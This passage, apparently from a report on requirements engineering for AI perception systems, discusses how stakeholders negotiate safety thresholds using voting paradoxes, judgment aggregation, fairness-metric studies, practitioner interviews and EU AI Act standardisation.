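Neither group believes that avoiding misses is 1.41 times as important as avoiding false alarms, although the result looks like a sensible compromise. A group can also shift the result in its favor by exaggerating. If the association had answered 9 instead of 4, the combined ratio would have been 2.12 and the method would have selected the 1% threshold.

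The questions are also hard to answer honestly because they are about importance in general and leave out how much the options differ. Avoiding misses matters more if the thresholds differ by a hundred missed pedestrians a year than if they differ by one. With three or more criteria, analysts can use the method to check whether a person's answers are consistent. Someone who rates safety four times as important as comfort, and comfort twice as important as price, should rate safety about eight times as important as price. This check catches careless answers, but a person can pass it while giving pedestrians almost no weight.

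Researchers have combined scoring with negotiation. *Quantitative WinWin* (2002) adds quantitative methods to Boehm's process, and *Requirements Negotiation Using Multi-Criteria Preference* adds an analysis of the parties' preferences across several criteria. The parties could use the scores to find options worth discussing and still require everyone to accept the final choice.

### Setting limits before bargaining

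Like the expected-cost formula for braking, weighted scoring lets enough comfort outweigh a death, unless the parties first set limits that no trade-off may cross and bargain only over the options that remain. Suppose tests of the three thresholds give these results:

| Brake above | Missed children per 1,000 | False alarms per car per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.4 | 12 |
| 3% | 0.9 | 4 |
| 10% | 3 | 1 |

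A limit of one missed child per 1,000 rules out the 10% threshold, however much the owners dislike false alarms. The two groups can still bargain over whether to set the threshold at 1% or 3%. For example, the association might accept 3% if the manufacturer also fits a better headlamp.

The owners may want a limit of their own. If they get a maximum of six false alarms a year, only the 3% threshold meets every limit. If they get a maximum of three, no threshold does, and the parties would have to relax a limit, pay for a better detector or restrict the conditions in which the car operates. They can therefore expect to argue about the limits as hard as they would have argued about the threshold.

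A fixed limit also treats similar results very differently. It rejects a detector that misses 1.01 children per 1,000 and accepts one that misses 0.99, but does not reward an improvement from 0.9 to 0.4, which would protect many more children. The bargaining has to provide an incentive to make that improvement.

### Votes, vetoes and authorities

A majority vote requires very little from the parties, because each only has to choose between two options. However, it overrides a minority, and it may produce no winner when there are three or more options.

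Suppose three parties have to decide whether a driverless taxi in heavy rain should stop at the roadside until the rain eases, slow to 30 km/h, or continue at 50 km/h.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians' association | Stop | Slow down | Carry on |
| Passengers' group | Slow down | Carry on | Stop |
| Taxi company | Carry on | Stop | Slow down |

The company ranks slowing down last because slow taxis hold up traffic and can still hit someone. In votes between two options at a time, stopping beats slowing down, slowing down beats carrying on, and carrying on beats stopping, each by two to one. Whichever option they choose, two of the three parties would prefer the same alternative.

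The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) credits the Marquis de Condorcet with discovering this paradox in 1785. The paradox gives power to whoever sets the order of the votes. If the parties first choose between stopping and slowing down, and then vote on the winner against carrying on, the taxi carries on. If they leave stopping until the last vote, the taxi stops.

A veto protects a minority better than a majority vote does, because each party can block any proposal. But nothing changes until all of them agree, so the interim rule favors whichever party prefers it. If the city bans driverless taxis in heavy rain until there is an agreement, the pedestrians' association already has what it wants and has little reason to negotiate. If the taxis already drive in all weathers, the company has little reason to negotiate. The parties should therefore settle the interim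 rule before they give anyone a veto.

They can also let a responsible authority decide, such as the regulator that licenses the taxis. It hears each party's evidence and arguments, chooses a rule, and publishes its reasons. This can produce a single answer by a fixed date, but the parties then obey the rule rather than agree on it. The authority may also depend on the company for test results, and a party that expects the regulator to rule in its favor has little reason to compromise beforehand. A right of appeal and access to the data would reduce these problems but not remove them.

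### When majorities contradict each other

A specification contains reasons as well as decisions, and voting on each of them separately can produce a contradiction. Suppose the pedestrians' association, the taxi company and the company that supplied the detector vote on three statements:

| | A: The detector is unreliable in rain | B: If it is unreliable in rain, the car must stop in rain | C: The car must stop in rain |
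|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians' association | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Taxi company | Yes | No | No |
| Supplier | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each party's views are consistent. The taxi company accepts that the detector is unreliable but thinks slowing down is enough. The supplier agrees that a car with an unreliable detector should stop, but thinks its detector works well. Together, however, they have adopted the statements that the detector is unreliable and that a car with an unreliable detector should stop, while rejecting the conclusion that the car should stop. Programmers will make the car stop if they read the first two statements but not if they read the third.

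List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars had noticed it in courts with several judges. In one of List and Pettit's examples, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. Each will support this only if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Two of the three answer yes to each question, but all three reject the purchase because each answers no to a different question.

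List and Pettit prove that the problem goes beyond majority voting. Their theorem applies to two or more people who judge a set of statements that includes at least two basic statements, the statement that both are true, and its denial. It assumes that each person's judgments are complete (they accept every statement or its denial), consistent (they never accept both) and deductively closed (they accept whatever follows from the statements they accept). No procedure can guarantee that the group's judgments also have these properties while meeting three conditions:

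- **Universal domain:** the procedure works for every possible combination of such individual judgments.
- **Anonymity:** the result stays the same if people swap their judgments.
- **Systematicity:** the group's judgment on each statement depends only on people's judgments on that statement, and in the same way for every statement.

The parties can escape the dilemma by giving something up:

| Escape | Result in the rain example | Cost |
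|---|---|---|
| Vote on A and B, then accept what follows | The car must stop | Two of the three parties oppose the result |
| Vote only on C | The car need not stop | The parties have no agreed reason |
| Accept only what a very large majority supports | No decision | The document stays incomplete |
| Let one party or an authority decide | Its judgments become the group's | The others lose their equal say |
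| Talk until the views line up | Depends on who changes their mind | It may never happen |

Voting on the reasons first keeps the document logical, but it can encourage people to lie. The taxi company believes A and opposes C. If it votes against A, that statement fails and the car need not stop. The parties may also disagree about which statements are the reasons. Someone who is certain that taxis must keep running could start by rejecting C and conclude that B is false.

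Requiring a very large majority, meaning more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of the votes, where *k* is the number of statements, guarantees that the group never contradicts itself. For three statements, that is more than two thirds, so three parties have to be unanimous. For ten statements, it is more than 90%. List and Pettit point out that a group that acts only on such strong agreement would usually get nothing done.

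Discussion can help even when it doesn't make everyone agree. *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) proves that the paradox disappears if people can be lined up so that, for every statement, all those who accept it are on one side and all those who reject it are on the other. With an odd number of people, majority voting then gives the middle person's judgments, which are consistent. No such line exists in the rain example, because a line has only two ends and each party, being alone in its view of one statement, would have to stand at one of them.

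In the rain example, the parties can also test the detector in rain instead of voting on A, because A is largely a question of fact. If the detector proves unreliable, the supplier, who accepts B, has to accept C as well, and there is a majority for stopping. If it proves reliable, the association loses this reason for stopping. The parties would first have to agree on what miss rate counts as "unreliable", which is a question of value, and they should do so before anyone knows the result.

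### What Arrow's theorem rules out

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved a better-known theorem about rankings in 1951. It concerns a fixed set of options and a finite number of people, each of whom ranks all the options, with ties allowed. A rule combines their rankings into a preference for the group. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives five conditions that such a rule might have to meet:

- **Unrestricted domain:** the rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
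- **Social ordering:** the result is always a ranking, possibly with ties, and never a cycle.
- **Weak Pareto:** if everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- **Non-dictatorship:** there is no person whose strict preferences the group always shares, whatever the others want.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the group's preference between two options depends only on how people rank those two against each other.

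Arrow's theorem states that if there are more than two options, no rule meets all five conditions.

Arrow's theorem applies to requirements when several parties want to agree in advance on a rule that ranks three or more options using only the parties' own rankings. They then have to decide which of the theorem's conditions to give up. If they vote on two options at a time, they give up social ordering, as the taxi example shows. If they award points for first, second and third place, they give up independence, so someone can change the order of two options by proposing another. If they always follow the regulator's ranking, they make the regulator a dictator in Arrow's sense.

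Many decisions about requirements fall outside the theorem. If there are only two options, majority voting meets all five conditions. It also works well when the options lie on one scale and each party prefers options closer to its favourite. If an odd number of parties vote on a speed limit for rain, the middle party's favourite beats every other proposal, as the economist Duncan Black showed in 1948. The taxi's three options lie on a scale of speed, but the company prefers both ends to the middle, which makes the cycle possible.

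Arrow also excluded how strongly people prefer each option, because he thought the strength of preferences could not be meaningfully compared between people. Weighted scoring uses this information, so the theorem does not apply to it, but its users have to defend making that comparison. The parties can also negotiate a new option that they all prefer. The theorem shows that no rule of the type Arrow studied can handle every disagreement, but a particular group may still be able to reach a good decision.

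List and Pettit compared the two theorems in another paper, also called *Aggregating sets of judgments*, and found that they are related but that neither is a trivial consequence of the other. *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments* (2026) describes how Dietrich and List later connected preferences and judgments in a single framework. Arrow's theorem matters when the parties to a specification rank alternatives for one requirement, and List and Pettit's matters when they vote on several statements that depend on each other.

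### Laypeople negotiating fairness metrics

In *EARN Fairness*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2024) studied what people do when they have to agree on a technical measure. They showed 18 people with no background in AI a model that rated people's credit as good or bad, using a dataset of 1,000 cases. EARN stands for explain, ask, review and negotiate.

Each participant first spent an hour alone with a researcher and an interactive tool. The tool explained eight fairness metrics, and participants chose their three favourites and set the amount of unfairness they would tolerate. Three metrics were especially popular:

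- **Conditional statistical parity** compares groups, such as men and women, among people who are alike in a relevant respect, such as employment. Each group should be equally likely to get a good rating.
- **Counterfactual fairness** requires that a person's rating would stay the same if only their age, gender or foreign-worker status were different.
- **Consistency** requires that similar people get similar ratings.

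Demographic parity, the metric AI researchers use most widely, was no participant's first choice. It requires that each group be equally likely to get a good rating, regardless of employment or savings. An expert who chose it for the participants would have misjudged their preferences.

The researchers then formed three teams of six, separating people with similar preferences. One person did not attend, so 17 took part in the negotiations. Each team had an hour to find a solution that every member approved, and the researchers did not interfere.

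Team 1 narrowed the list by majority vote until its members were split three to three between conditional statistical parity and counterfactual fairness. After discussing their reasons, they decided to use conditional statistical parity first and counterfactual fairness if someone complained. Team 2's members each explained their favourite metric, but nobody changed their mind. They then tried voting, but would accept only a unanimous result and did not reach one, so they combined conditional statistical parity with the other two popular metrics. A few people dominated Team 3's debate, and the team decided to apply counterfactual fairness first and conditional statistical parity second.

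All three teams reached agreement by combining metrics. A points system would have given a slightly different result. With three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third, conditional statistical parity gets 36, consistency 23 and counterfactual fairness 21. Yet all three teams included counterfactual fairness in their agreement, and only Team 2 included consistency. One member of Team 1 argued against consistency because it was hard to explain which people count as similar, an objection that could not be seen in the points.

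The study is good evidence that laypeople can discuss such metrics and reach a joint decision after a careful explanation, although eight participants found the tool mentally demanding. It is weak evidence about disputes between opposing interests, because all the participants were people whom a credit model might rate, no bank or regulator took part, and the decisions had no real consequences for the participants. The teams also had to agree only on metrics. When participants set their own limits, the gap they would tolerate between groups ranged from 0 to 30 percentage points, and stakeholders negotiating a safety requirement would have to agree on that number too.

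Fairness is also different from safety, since a detector can treat adults and children equally by missing many of both. Team 1's solution depends on the bank being able to review an application again after a complaint. Reviewing a car's braking decision cannot undo a collision, so the car would have to meet both of the combined requirements from the start, which may be impossible or expensive.

The procedure itself carries over better. The parties to a braking specification could learn privately what a miss rate means and write down their own limits before they hear anyone else's. They could also decide in advance what to do if they deadlock. Team 2's experience suggests that the parties should not take turns defending their positions, although one team is very little evidence.

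### Recording an unresolved disagreement

Developers can leave some contradictions unresolved for a time, as Steve Easterbrook and Bashar Nuseibeh argued in "Using ViewPoints for Inconsistency Management" (1996). In their approach, each party's view stays in its own description, and developers record where the descriptions conflict. They can check a conflict again when one of the descriptions changes. Forcing early agreement could hide a real disagreement or rule out a better option that nobody has thought of yet.

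While the taxi is in development and engineers are testing the detector, it makes sense to keep both the association's rule that it must stop in rain and the company's rule that it may carry on in the document. On the road, however, the taxi can follow only one of them, and if its software contains both, its behaviour may depend on the order in which a programmer happened to write them. Every released version therefore needs one definite rule, even if the parties still disagree about it.

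An entry for such a value might look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Provisional value | In rain heavier than 4 mm an hour, the taxi drives at no more than 30 km/h |
| Rationale | At this speed it stopped for every adult in the track tests |
| Dissent | The pedestrians' association wants it to stop, because the tests included no children |
| Responsible owner | The taxi company's head of safety, by name |
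| Trigger for review | A collision with a person in rain, a miss rate in rain more than twice the dry-weather rate, or six months, whichever comes first |

The dissent should include the reason, so that the parties know what evidence could settle the matter. In this case, that evidence would come from tests with child-sized dummies. The owner must have the power to change the value. Since this owner works for the company, the association should also be able to call a review.

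Written records also prevent people from changing an agreement in their heads. Boehm recalls monthly meetings for a $100 million American defence programme, after which the participants went home and independently "reinterpreted" what they had agreed. They took six months to reach a shared vision. The later WinWin tool linked each agreement to the win conditions, issues and options behind it, and its developers experimented with software that could reopen a negotiation when it detected a broken agreement. For the taxi, software could easily detect the six-month date, but people would have to check recordings to find the miss rate.

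The record also has to be short enough to maintain. *Process Implications of Social Networking-Based Requirements Negotiation Tools* describes a wiki version of WinWin in which teams averaged 30 to 50 pages each, and calls the work of keeping them up to date a "huge" burden. If most requirements are as uncontroversial as those in the library projects, the parties can write full entries only for the few they still dispute.

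The parties also have to choose the provisional value while they disagree. One approach is to prefer the value that would lead to harm that is easier to remedy. The company can compensate a stranded passenger but cannot bring back a dead pedestrian, which is a strong reason for stopping in the rain. However, a stopped taxi can be hit from behind, and taxis that never drive in rain provide no evidence of how well they would do so. Unless the parties pay for tests on a closed track, the provisional rule could easily become permanent.

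A temporary rule can also become permanent because it suits the party responsible for reviewing it. If the taxis may drive at 30 km/h until the review, the company gains from every month of delay. The parties could instead agree that the permission ends after six months unless they renew it. Without renewal, the taxis would have to stop in heavy rain, so the company would have a good reason to arrange the review and bring the test results.

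## What development teams report about reaching agreement

Negotiation and voting both require parties who know what they want and can write it down. Interviews with people who build perception systems, the parts of a car that detect what is around it, suggest that teams often cannot do this until the work is well under way, by which time the system has usually changed.

### Requirements that fall behind the system

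Saeeda and Abraham (2026) interviewed 13 practitioners and three researchers between March and June 2025 for *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*. The paper reports 13 companies, but its list of interviewees names only 11. The paper is about "requirements debt", the build-up of incomplete, contradictory or outdated requirements. The term compares a shortcut in software development to a loan because the team has to do extra work later to make up for it.

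*Semantic drift* occurs when the document describes behaviour that the system no longer has. Suppose the specification for the braking car covers where pedestrians are, and a later version of the detector also predicts where they will be in two seconds. If the controller starts to use these predictions, the car brakes on them even though nobody has agreed to their error rate. A *validation backlog* builds up when new versions arrive faster than anyone can test them. If a version arrives every four weeks and a full round of tests takes six, three versions arrive in the time it takes to test two.

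Agreements also differ by region. One engineering manager said that safety tests once came only from Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars, but that individual countries now adjust them. The parties therefore have to keep several versions of one agreement up to date. Saeeda and Abraham blame scattered ownership and unclear accountability for the spread of the gaps.

The study is good evidence that requirements keep changing, but weaker evidence about the consequences. The interviewers asked about changing requirements, and the researchers identified the kinds of debt when they analysed the answers. Few of the printed quotations describe an out-of-date document. In the one offered for semantic drift, the interviewee says only that a good perception system has to track objects and predict where they will go. The researchers did not count how many requirements were out of date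 in any project.

Two interviewees described judging new versions by different values. A machine-learning engineer accepted that a new version may do worse in one respect if it improves something more important. A solution architect said their team judges accuracy by the worst scenario. Suppose an updated detector finds 200 more adults in a test but misses 20 more children. The engineer could release it if the gain for adults seemed more important, but the architect could not if children were already the group the detector found least often. The two worked for different companies and never had to agree, but a carmaker and a supplier with these habits could sign the same specification and then argue over updates like this one.

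Several complaints from older interviews recur in the 2026 study, including unclear performance thresholds, weak links between requirements and data, and safety evidence that lags behind the system. The study does not mention two others, the lack of a measure of data variety and the secrecy of suppliers. The interviewers asked about changing requirements, so these omissions are very little evidence that anyone has solved either problem.

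### The missing measure of variety

The sentence "data shall be collected under varying weather conditions", which everyone can sign because it demands nothing definite, comes from a real project. A developer with 20 years' experience quoted it and asked what it meant. He or she was one of ten people interviewed by Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023), in *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*. The interviewees came from five companies, among them a carmaker and a maker of telephone networks, and from universities. The researchers sorted their answers into 17 challenges in six groups:

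- no guidelines for selecting data
- unclear operating conditions
- safety standards that do not suit machine learning
- model decisions that nobody can explain
- no clear conditions for a runtime monitor to check
- the computing power that monitors use up

Six of the ten said they lacked requirements for how varied the data should be or when a dataset was complete. One asked how much of the data should show darkness, rain or snow. Another doubted that any good measure of variety existed.

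A percentage specifies how much of the data must show a condition, but not how varied that data must be. If the parties agree that 15% of the images must show rain, a supplier can meet the requirement by filming them all on one wet afternoon in one street, or over 100 days in 20 towns. A detector trained on the first set may have learned little about rain elsewhere. Similarly, 3,000 images of children may show 3,000 children or ten children 300 times each. Requiring every pair of listed conditions to occur in the data helps somewhat, but it covers only the conditions that somebody thought to list.

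An interviewee in another study raised the same worry about children, asking how to tell whether a dataset includes enough of them and enough variety among them. *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues, 2023) reports on seven interview sessions, most of them with groups, held between December 2021 and April 2022 with 19 participants from five companies.

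Without a measure, teams rely on habit. Heyn and colleagues found that people select data using practices that developed over time and were never properly documented. The parties may then believe they have agreed on the data when they are actually following the choices of whoever picked the images for the last project.

Unclear operating conditions create a circular problem. A team cannot say which images it needs until it knows where the car will drive, and it cannot promise that the car will work in snow until it has seen how the detector handles images of snow. Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues (2023) report in *Automotive Perception Software Development* that one safety engineer's team deals with this by testing the system, finding the situations that trigger dangerous behaviour, and restricting the operational design domain until the remaining situations are acceptable.

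This is sensible engineering, but it leaves the people running the tests to decide what "acceptable" means, often long after the requirements were signed.

### Models that the buyer cannot inspect

Engineers normally prepare for faults with a failure model, a description of how each part can fail and what happens next. For example, a worn brake pad lengthens the stopping distance by a known amount, so engineers can set a limit on wear. Four of the ten people Heyn and colleagues interviewed said they could see only what went into a learned model and what came out. When the car did something wrong, one of them could not tell whether it had misread the scene, planned badly or carried out a good plan badly.

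This interviewee gave two reasons: a neural network is hard to understand even for someone who can inspect it, and the supplier did not want to reveal the details. A supplier that has spent years on a detector does not want a customer to copy it or pass it to a competitor.

Secrecy makes it harder to agree on a runtime monitor. Five interviewees had trouble deciding what a monitor should check. A common candidate is the detector's confidence, but a buyer who doesn't know how confidence relates to actual mistakes cannot say whether the monitor should raise the alarm at 40% or 70%. Heyn and colleagues therefore recommend that companies avoid restrictive protection of intellectual property.

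Full disclosure might achieve less than this suggests, since the carmaker could not learn from the model's parameters when the detector fails. The supplier could keep the parameters secret and share a description of the training data and the miss rates at each confidence level, which are more useful for setting a threshold. Some carmakers already inspect confidential material in joint reviews at their suppliers' premises. One participant in the annotation study by Heyn and colleagues said a carmaker has to evaluate a supplier's claims itself because it may have to prove in court that it took proper care.

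Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2024) extended the ten-interview study in *An empirical investigation of challenges of specifying training data and runtime monitors* and asked six specialists whether requirements engineering could play a crucial role in balancing secrecy against the information needed for a safety argument. Four agreed, one was neutral and one disagreed.

Developers also complained that responsibility for safety shifts from the learned model to a conventional monitor that watches it. ISO 26262, the main standard for the safety of vehicle electronics, gives acceptable failure rates for hardware. For software it prescribes a careful development process, which gives little guidance on a network that is wrong in a certain share of cases. Companies therefore often treat the model as not safety-critical and base the whole safety case on the monitor. One developer objected that safety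 should come from the model and the monitor together.

Relying on the monitor alone has technical drawbacks, because the monitor needs memory and computing power that the car may not have to spare, and it can reject correct detections, as SMIRK's check did. It also affects who has to agree to what. If only the monitor has a safety requirement, the detector's supplier can deliver a model that misses many children without breaking any safety requirement, and the monitor's developers have to make up for it.

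### Requirements that prove impossible

Parties can agree on a precise requirement and later discover that nobody can meet it. Two participants in the study by Habibullah and colleagues described clients who brought well-written requirements for labelled data. When the team looked at the client's images, it found that no one could label them as accurately as required. In a hypothetical case, a client may want the outline of every pedestrian to be accurate to 2 centimetres at 100 metres, when one pixel of its camera covers 6 centimetres at that distance.

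Other requirements cannot be met with any data. A participant in the annotation study said that customers usually ask for a system that never misses a pedestrian. Nahar and Lewis (2021), in *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems*, report the opposite demand, from a project manager who wanted to claim that a system had no false positives. Their study covers 45 practitioners in 28 organisations, from start-ups to large technology companies. Neither can be guaranteed in a useful car, because reducing misses increases false alarms and vice versa.

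The supplier that was told never to miss a pedestrian broke the demand down until each component had a feasible target. This is a reasonable way to get the work done, but it means that an engineer at the supplier chooses the car's actual miss rate while the customer signs a promise of perfection. The customer never has to state or defend how many missed pedestrians it would tolerate.

Breaking a requirement down can also go wrong when everyone accepts the original figure. One of Habibullah and colleagues' interviewees described a car that is allowed to hit an object no more than once in a billion hours. Another explained that teams use several sensors and algorithms side by side, so that they are very unlikely to all miss the same pedestrian. If three detectors each miss one pedestrian in 1,000 and their mistakes are independent, all three miss the same person once in a billion cases (1,000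 × 1,000 × 1,000).

But suppose that all three detectors miss the same one pedestrian in 10,000, perhaps because of an unusual coat that none of them saw in training. Each detector can still have a miss rate of one in 1,000, but all three miss the same person at least 100,000 times as often as the calculation predicts, because it assumes that their errors are independent. The parties can therefore agree completely on values and still underestimate the risk.

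Because of such surprises, teams rarely write a full data specification at the start. They record some data, label it, train a model and look at where it does badly. If it misses cyclists at night, they ask for more images of cyclists at night and repeat the process. When an outside company supplies the labels, the two firms also work out the categories and the required accuracy by trial and error. This makes it hard to follow the proposal that a client should approve the test data before development begins.

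People may also discover their values late, like the librarians in the WinWin projects who wanted to renegotiate after seeing a prototype. One participant expected to start with rough requirements and learn from road tests exactly how the car should behave. Such tests can change the minds only of people who take part, and passengers are much more likely to take part than pedestrians.

### Words, labels and bargaining power

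Some disagreements disappear once people explain what they mean. According to Nahar and Lewis, data scientists may use "performance" to mean how often a model is right, while many software engineers take it to mean how quickly the program responds. If the parties agree to "improve performance in rain", one team may make the detector more accurate but slower, when the other may have wanted it faster, even if less accurate.

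The same problem is harder to solve for labels, because hundreds of people may have to apply one definition. A participant in the annotation study by Heyn and colleagues found that annotators read the instructions so differently that one type of object had different labels in different images. This was a bigger problem for the team than a bounding box drawn two pixels too wide. Another participant mentioned lane changes, where annotators have to record which vehicles are in the car's own lane while the car is between two lanes.

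This study draws on the same 19 interviewees as Habibullah and colleagues' study, so neither independently confirms the other. It adds a workshop with 25 people from industry, who voted on which problems mattered most. Among the annotation problems, consistency came first with five of 31 votes (16%), one more than each of the next three problems, so the ranking means very little. Nobody voted for pixel precision, however, which fits what the interviewees said.

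Some of the annotators' questions are about values. One participant wondered whether a wrong label is worse than an honest "unclear". Annotators also have to work quickly, with 20 seconds per image in the paper's example. A company that buys the cheapest labels may therefore get less careful ones, even if the contract doesn't set a lower standard.

Unequal power affects agreements inside companies as well as between them. Nahar and Lewis found that the team building the model usually depends on someone else for data and has little power to ask for more. One data scientist received a spreadsheet with 50 rows to build a model from. Another team could not get data from its own company's data department because it could not easily show that the project would make money. A team in that position could agree that a detector needs many more images of children and still have no way to get them.

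In 13 of the 28 organisations, developers built the model first and designed the product around it. The product team joined later and had little power to change anything, and the model's existing capabilities shaped the requirements. A safety requirement written after the model is built is likely to specify a miss rate that the detector has already reached.

### Disagreements about values and about facts

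The studies list most of these difficulties together as challenges, but disputes about facts need different remedies from disputes about values, as with the braking threshold.

| Reported difficulty | What the parties disagree about | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| "Performance" has two meanings | Often nothing, once they explain the word | A glossary with examples |
| Labels of the same object differ | Wording, and sometimes which mistake is worse | Sample images, then a decision on doubtful cases |
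| The client's images are too coarse | Feasibility | A trial on a small sample before signing |
| Nobody knows how much rain is enough | Partly facts, partly whose risk counts | Training with different amounts, then negotiation |
| The supplier hides its model | Commercial interests | Limited disclosure, or an independent examiner |
| A new version is better for adults and worse for children | Values | A limit for each group, agreed in advance |

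Few interviewees described open disagreement about values. Most talked about measures, data, contracts and tools. Fairness rarely came up as a requirement in Nahar and Lewis's study. Only two participants from model teams said they had received a fairness requirement, and many said fairness was not yet a concern. This may be because development teams mostly share the same values, or because the people who would object were never asked.

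The samples make the second explanation more likely. The studies draw on five separate sets of interviews with at most 100 people in all, and researchers in Gothenburg conducted every set except Nahar and Lewis's. The Gothenburg interviewees came largely from the Swedish car industry and its suppliers. Nahar and Lewis covered more industries and countries, but interviewed few managers and no clients. None of the interviewees in any of the studies took part as a pedestrian, a cyclist or a passenger.

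One of Habibullah and colleagues' interviewees said that most negotiation takes place with "direct stakeholders", meaning the colleagues who use a team's output in the next stage of development. For the team that labels images, these are the people who train the detector. Every team in the chain can satisfy the next one while pedestrians take no part in any of the negotiations.

### The evidence for the proposed remedies

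In their 2024 extension, Heyn and colleagues propose shared architecture views. Each view describes one aspect of the system, such as its hardware, training data or operating conditions, and rules connect the views. For example, the data view might require images above a certain brightness because people are invisible in darker ones. A runtime monitor can then measure brightness on the road and raise an alarm when it falls below the same level. If someone later changes the level in one view, the rule shows that the other view no longer matches.

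This could catch some of the semantic drift that Saeeda and Abraham describe, but the evidence for it is thin. Heyn and colleagues matched the difficulties from their ten interviews to views from an earlier framework, largely by their own judgement. They found no match for two of the six groups of difficulties, the cost of monitors and unsuitable standards, and they did not build or test a prototype as part of the study. Even if the views work as intended, they will only show the parties that two numbers differ, and the parties will still have to choose between them.

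A common language for requirements is a remedy for misunderstandings. In their master's thesis, *Requirement representation for safety-critical and fairness aware automotive perception systems*, Jakobsson and Rohacova (2024) examined one that would give a carmaker and its suppliers the same descriptions of driving conditions, system parts and types of information. The ten interviewees, who came from one carmaker, its suppliers and research, thought the language had potential, but Jakobsson and Rohacova concluded that its feasibility was still unclear. The research project to which the thesis belonged was still developing the language in workshops that the students observed, so the interviewees were largely judging an idea.

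A shared definition of "heavy rain" would prevent a lot of confusion between a carmaker and a supplier. They would still have to agree on how many pedestrians the detector may miss in heavy rain, and the definition could make any disagreement about that number more obvious. That would be an improvement, since they could then argue about it before the car is on the road.

Iterative contracts have more support from practitioners. Usually, a carmaker sends written requirements to several suppliers and picks the cheapest. A participant in the annotation study said this had been hard enough with ordinary software and was impossible with machine learning. The participant's company had instead chosen a supplier that it could talk to and that would adapt the work without renegotiating the commercial terms each time. The company accepted that this supplier was neither the cheapest nor necessarily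 the most accurate.

These accounts explain why companies want such contracts, but they do not show that the contracts make cars safer, because nobody compared projects with and without them. Two friendly companies that make changes informally could also weaken a target without an outside party hearing of it. The parties could leave the training data open to revision but, as with the test data, require everyone's consent to allow a higher miss rate.

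Nahar and Lewis recommend that parties who work at a distance make more formal agreements, with written expectations for the amount and quality of data. They were surprised that such agreements were rare, even when one company hired another to collect or label data. They also suggest involving data scientists when the product team first discusses requirements, so that someone can immediately reject a promise such as "no false positives". The organisations that developed the product and the model in parallel reported fewer problems, but there were only two.

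Saeeda and Abraham propose a debt register for requirements that go out of date. It would list the tests a team has postponed and the rules the system does not yet meet. They did not try one out. It would cost little, and a regulator or a pedestrians' association could read it more easily than a full specification. That might make a company hesitate to keep one, since after a crash it would show which tests the company knew it had skipped.

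## Specifications agreed by an industry or with the public

A carmaker and its supplier can agree on a miss rate and renegotiate it a year later. Other groups write requirements for a whole industry, or for everyone who uses a product, and most of the people concerned never meet. Three recent efforts do this for AI. A European committee is writing technical standards to support the EU AI Act. Independent experts have drafted a code of practice for developers of general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots. Two of those developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, have asked members of the public how a model should behave.

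| | Who could take part | How disagreements end | Who has the last word |
|---|---|---|---|
| European standards | Experts sent by national standards bodies, and interest groups | Discussion, then a vote by the national bodies | The European Commission decides whether the standard has legal effect |
| Code of practice | Nearly 1,000 developers, researchers and organisations | The chairs choose the wording | The Commission and member states approve the code, and each company decides whether to sign |
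| Public input | About 1,000 members of the public each time | Researchers combine votes or rankings | The developer |

### How a standards committee defines consensus

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC define consensus in their Guide 2, which their European counterparts have adopted as EN 45020. It means general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests". It does not require unanimity, but the committee must have tried to take everyone's views into account and to reconcile conflicting arguments.

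The absence of "sustained" opposition is a weaker condition than value consensus, which requires every participating stakeholder to accept the text. Suppose a patients' group objects to a draft rule on testing heart monitors because the rule doesn't require enough patients over 80. If the group repeats its objection at every meeting, the committee will find it hard to claim consensus. If the group runs out of money and stops attending, its opposition is no longer "sustained", so its silence can count as agreement under the definition. Somebody also has to judge whether patients are an "important part" of the interests concerned.

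One advantage of the weaker condition over a veto is that a single company cannot block a standard for years to protect its own product.

### Who writes the standards for the AI Act

CEN and CENELEC are private organisations whose members are the national standards bodies of 34 European countries. In June 2021 they set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21. The European Commission later asked them for standards on the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including the data rules in Article 10. The Commission explains that these harmonised standards translate legal requirements into technical specifications.

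A company does not have to follow a harmonised EU standard, but if it does, the authorities presume that its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. This presumption of conformity applies only once the European Commission has published a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

Most of what outsiders know about the committee comes from a dispute over its secrecy. In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. The group argued that a few large companies dominated the committee's work, and that the public should be able to see who the experts work for and read the minutes of their meetings.

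The European Commission replied in February 2026. Seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as observers, advising on the law and commenting on drafts, but they do not vote or write the text. EU law provides for four organisations to represent small businesses, consumers, environmental interests and workers. The small-business organisation chairs the working group responsible for risk management and quality management, and the consumer organisation, ANEC, has experts in every working group. The environmental organisation mostly watches. Other participants include 5Rights, which campaigns for children's rights online.

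The Commission responded to the charge of dominance by citing a March 2025 questionnaire. According to the results, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independent experts make up more than half of the committee. The Commission also argued that the work needs people who know how companies build these systems, and that companies will be the main users of the standards.

The questionnaire is weak evidence against the complaint. The Commission gave no response rate, and the public cannot access the platform that holds the results. The platform lists the national body that appointed each expert but not the expert's employer, so an "independent" expert may consult for a large technology company. A headcount also leaves out how many hours each person can spend on a draft. A company can assign an engineer full time, while ANEC gets an average of €1.37 million a year from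 the EU for all its standards work, of which AI is only a part. The Commission acknowledges that the length of the process and the cost of taking part still make it hard for such organisations to contribute. But outsiders cannot confirm that a few companies dominate, because of the same secrecy.

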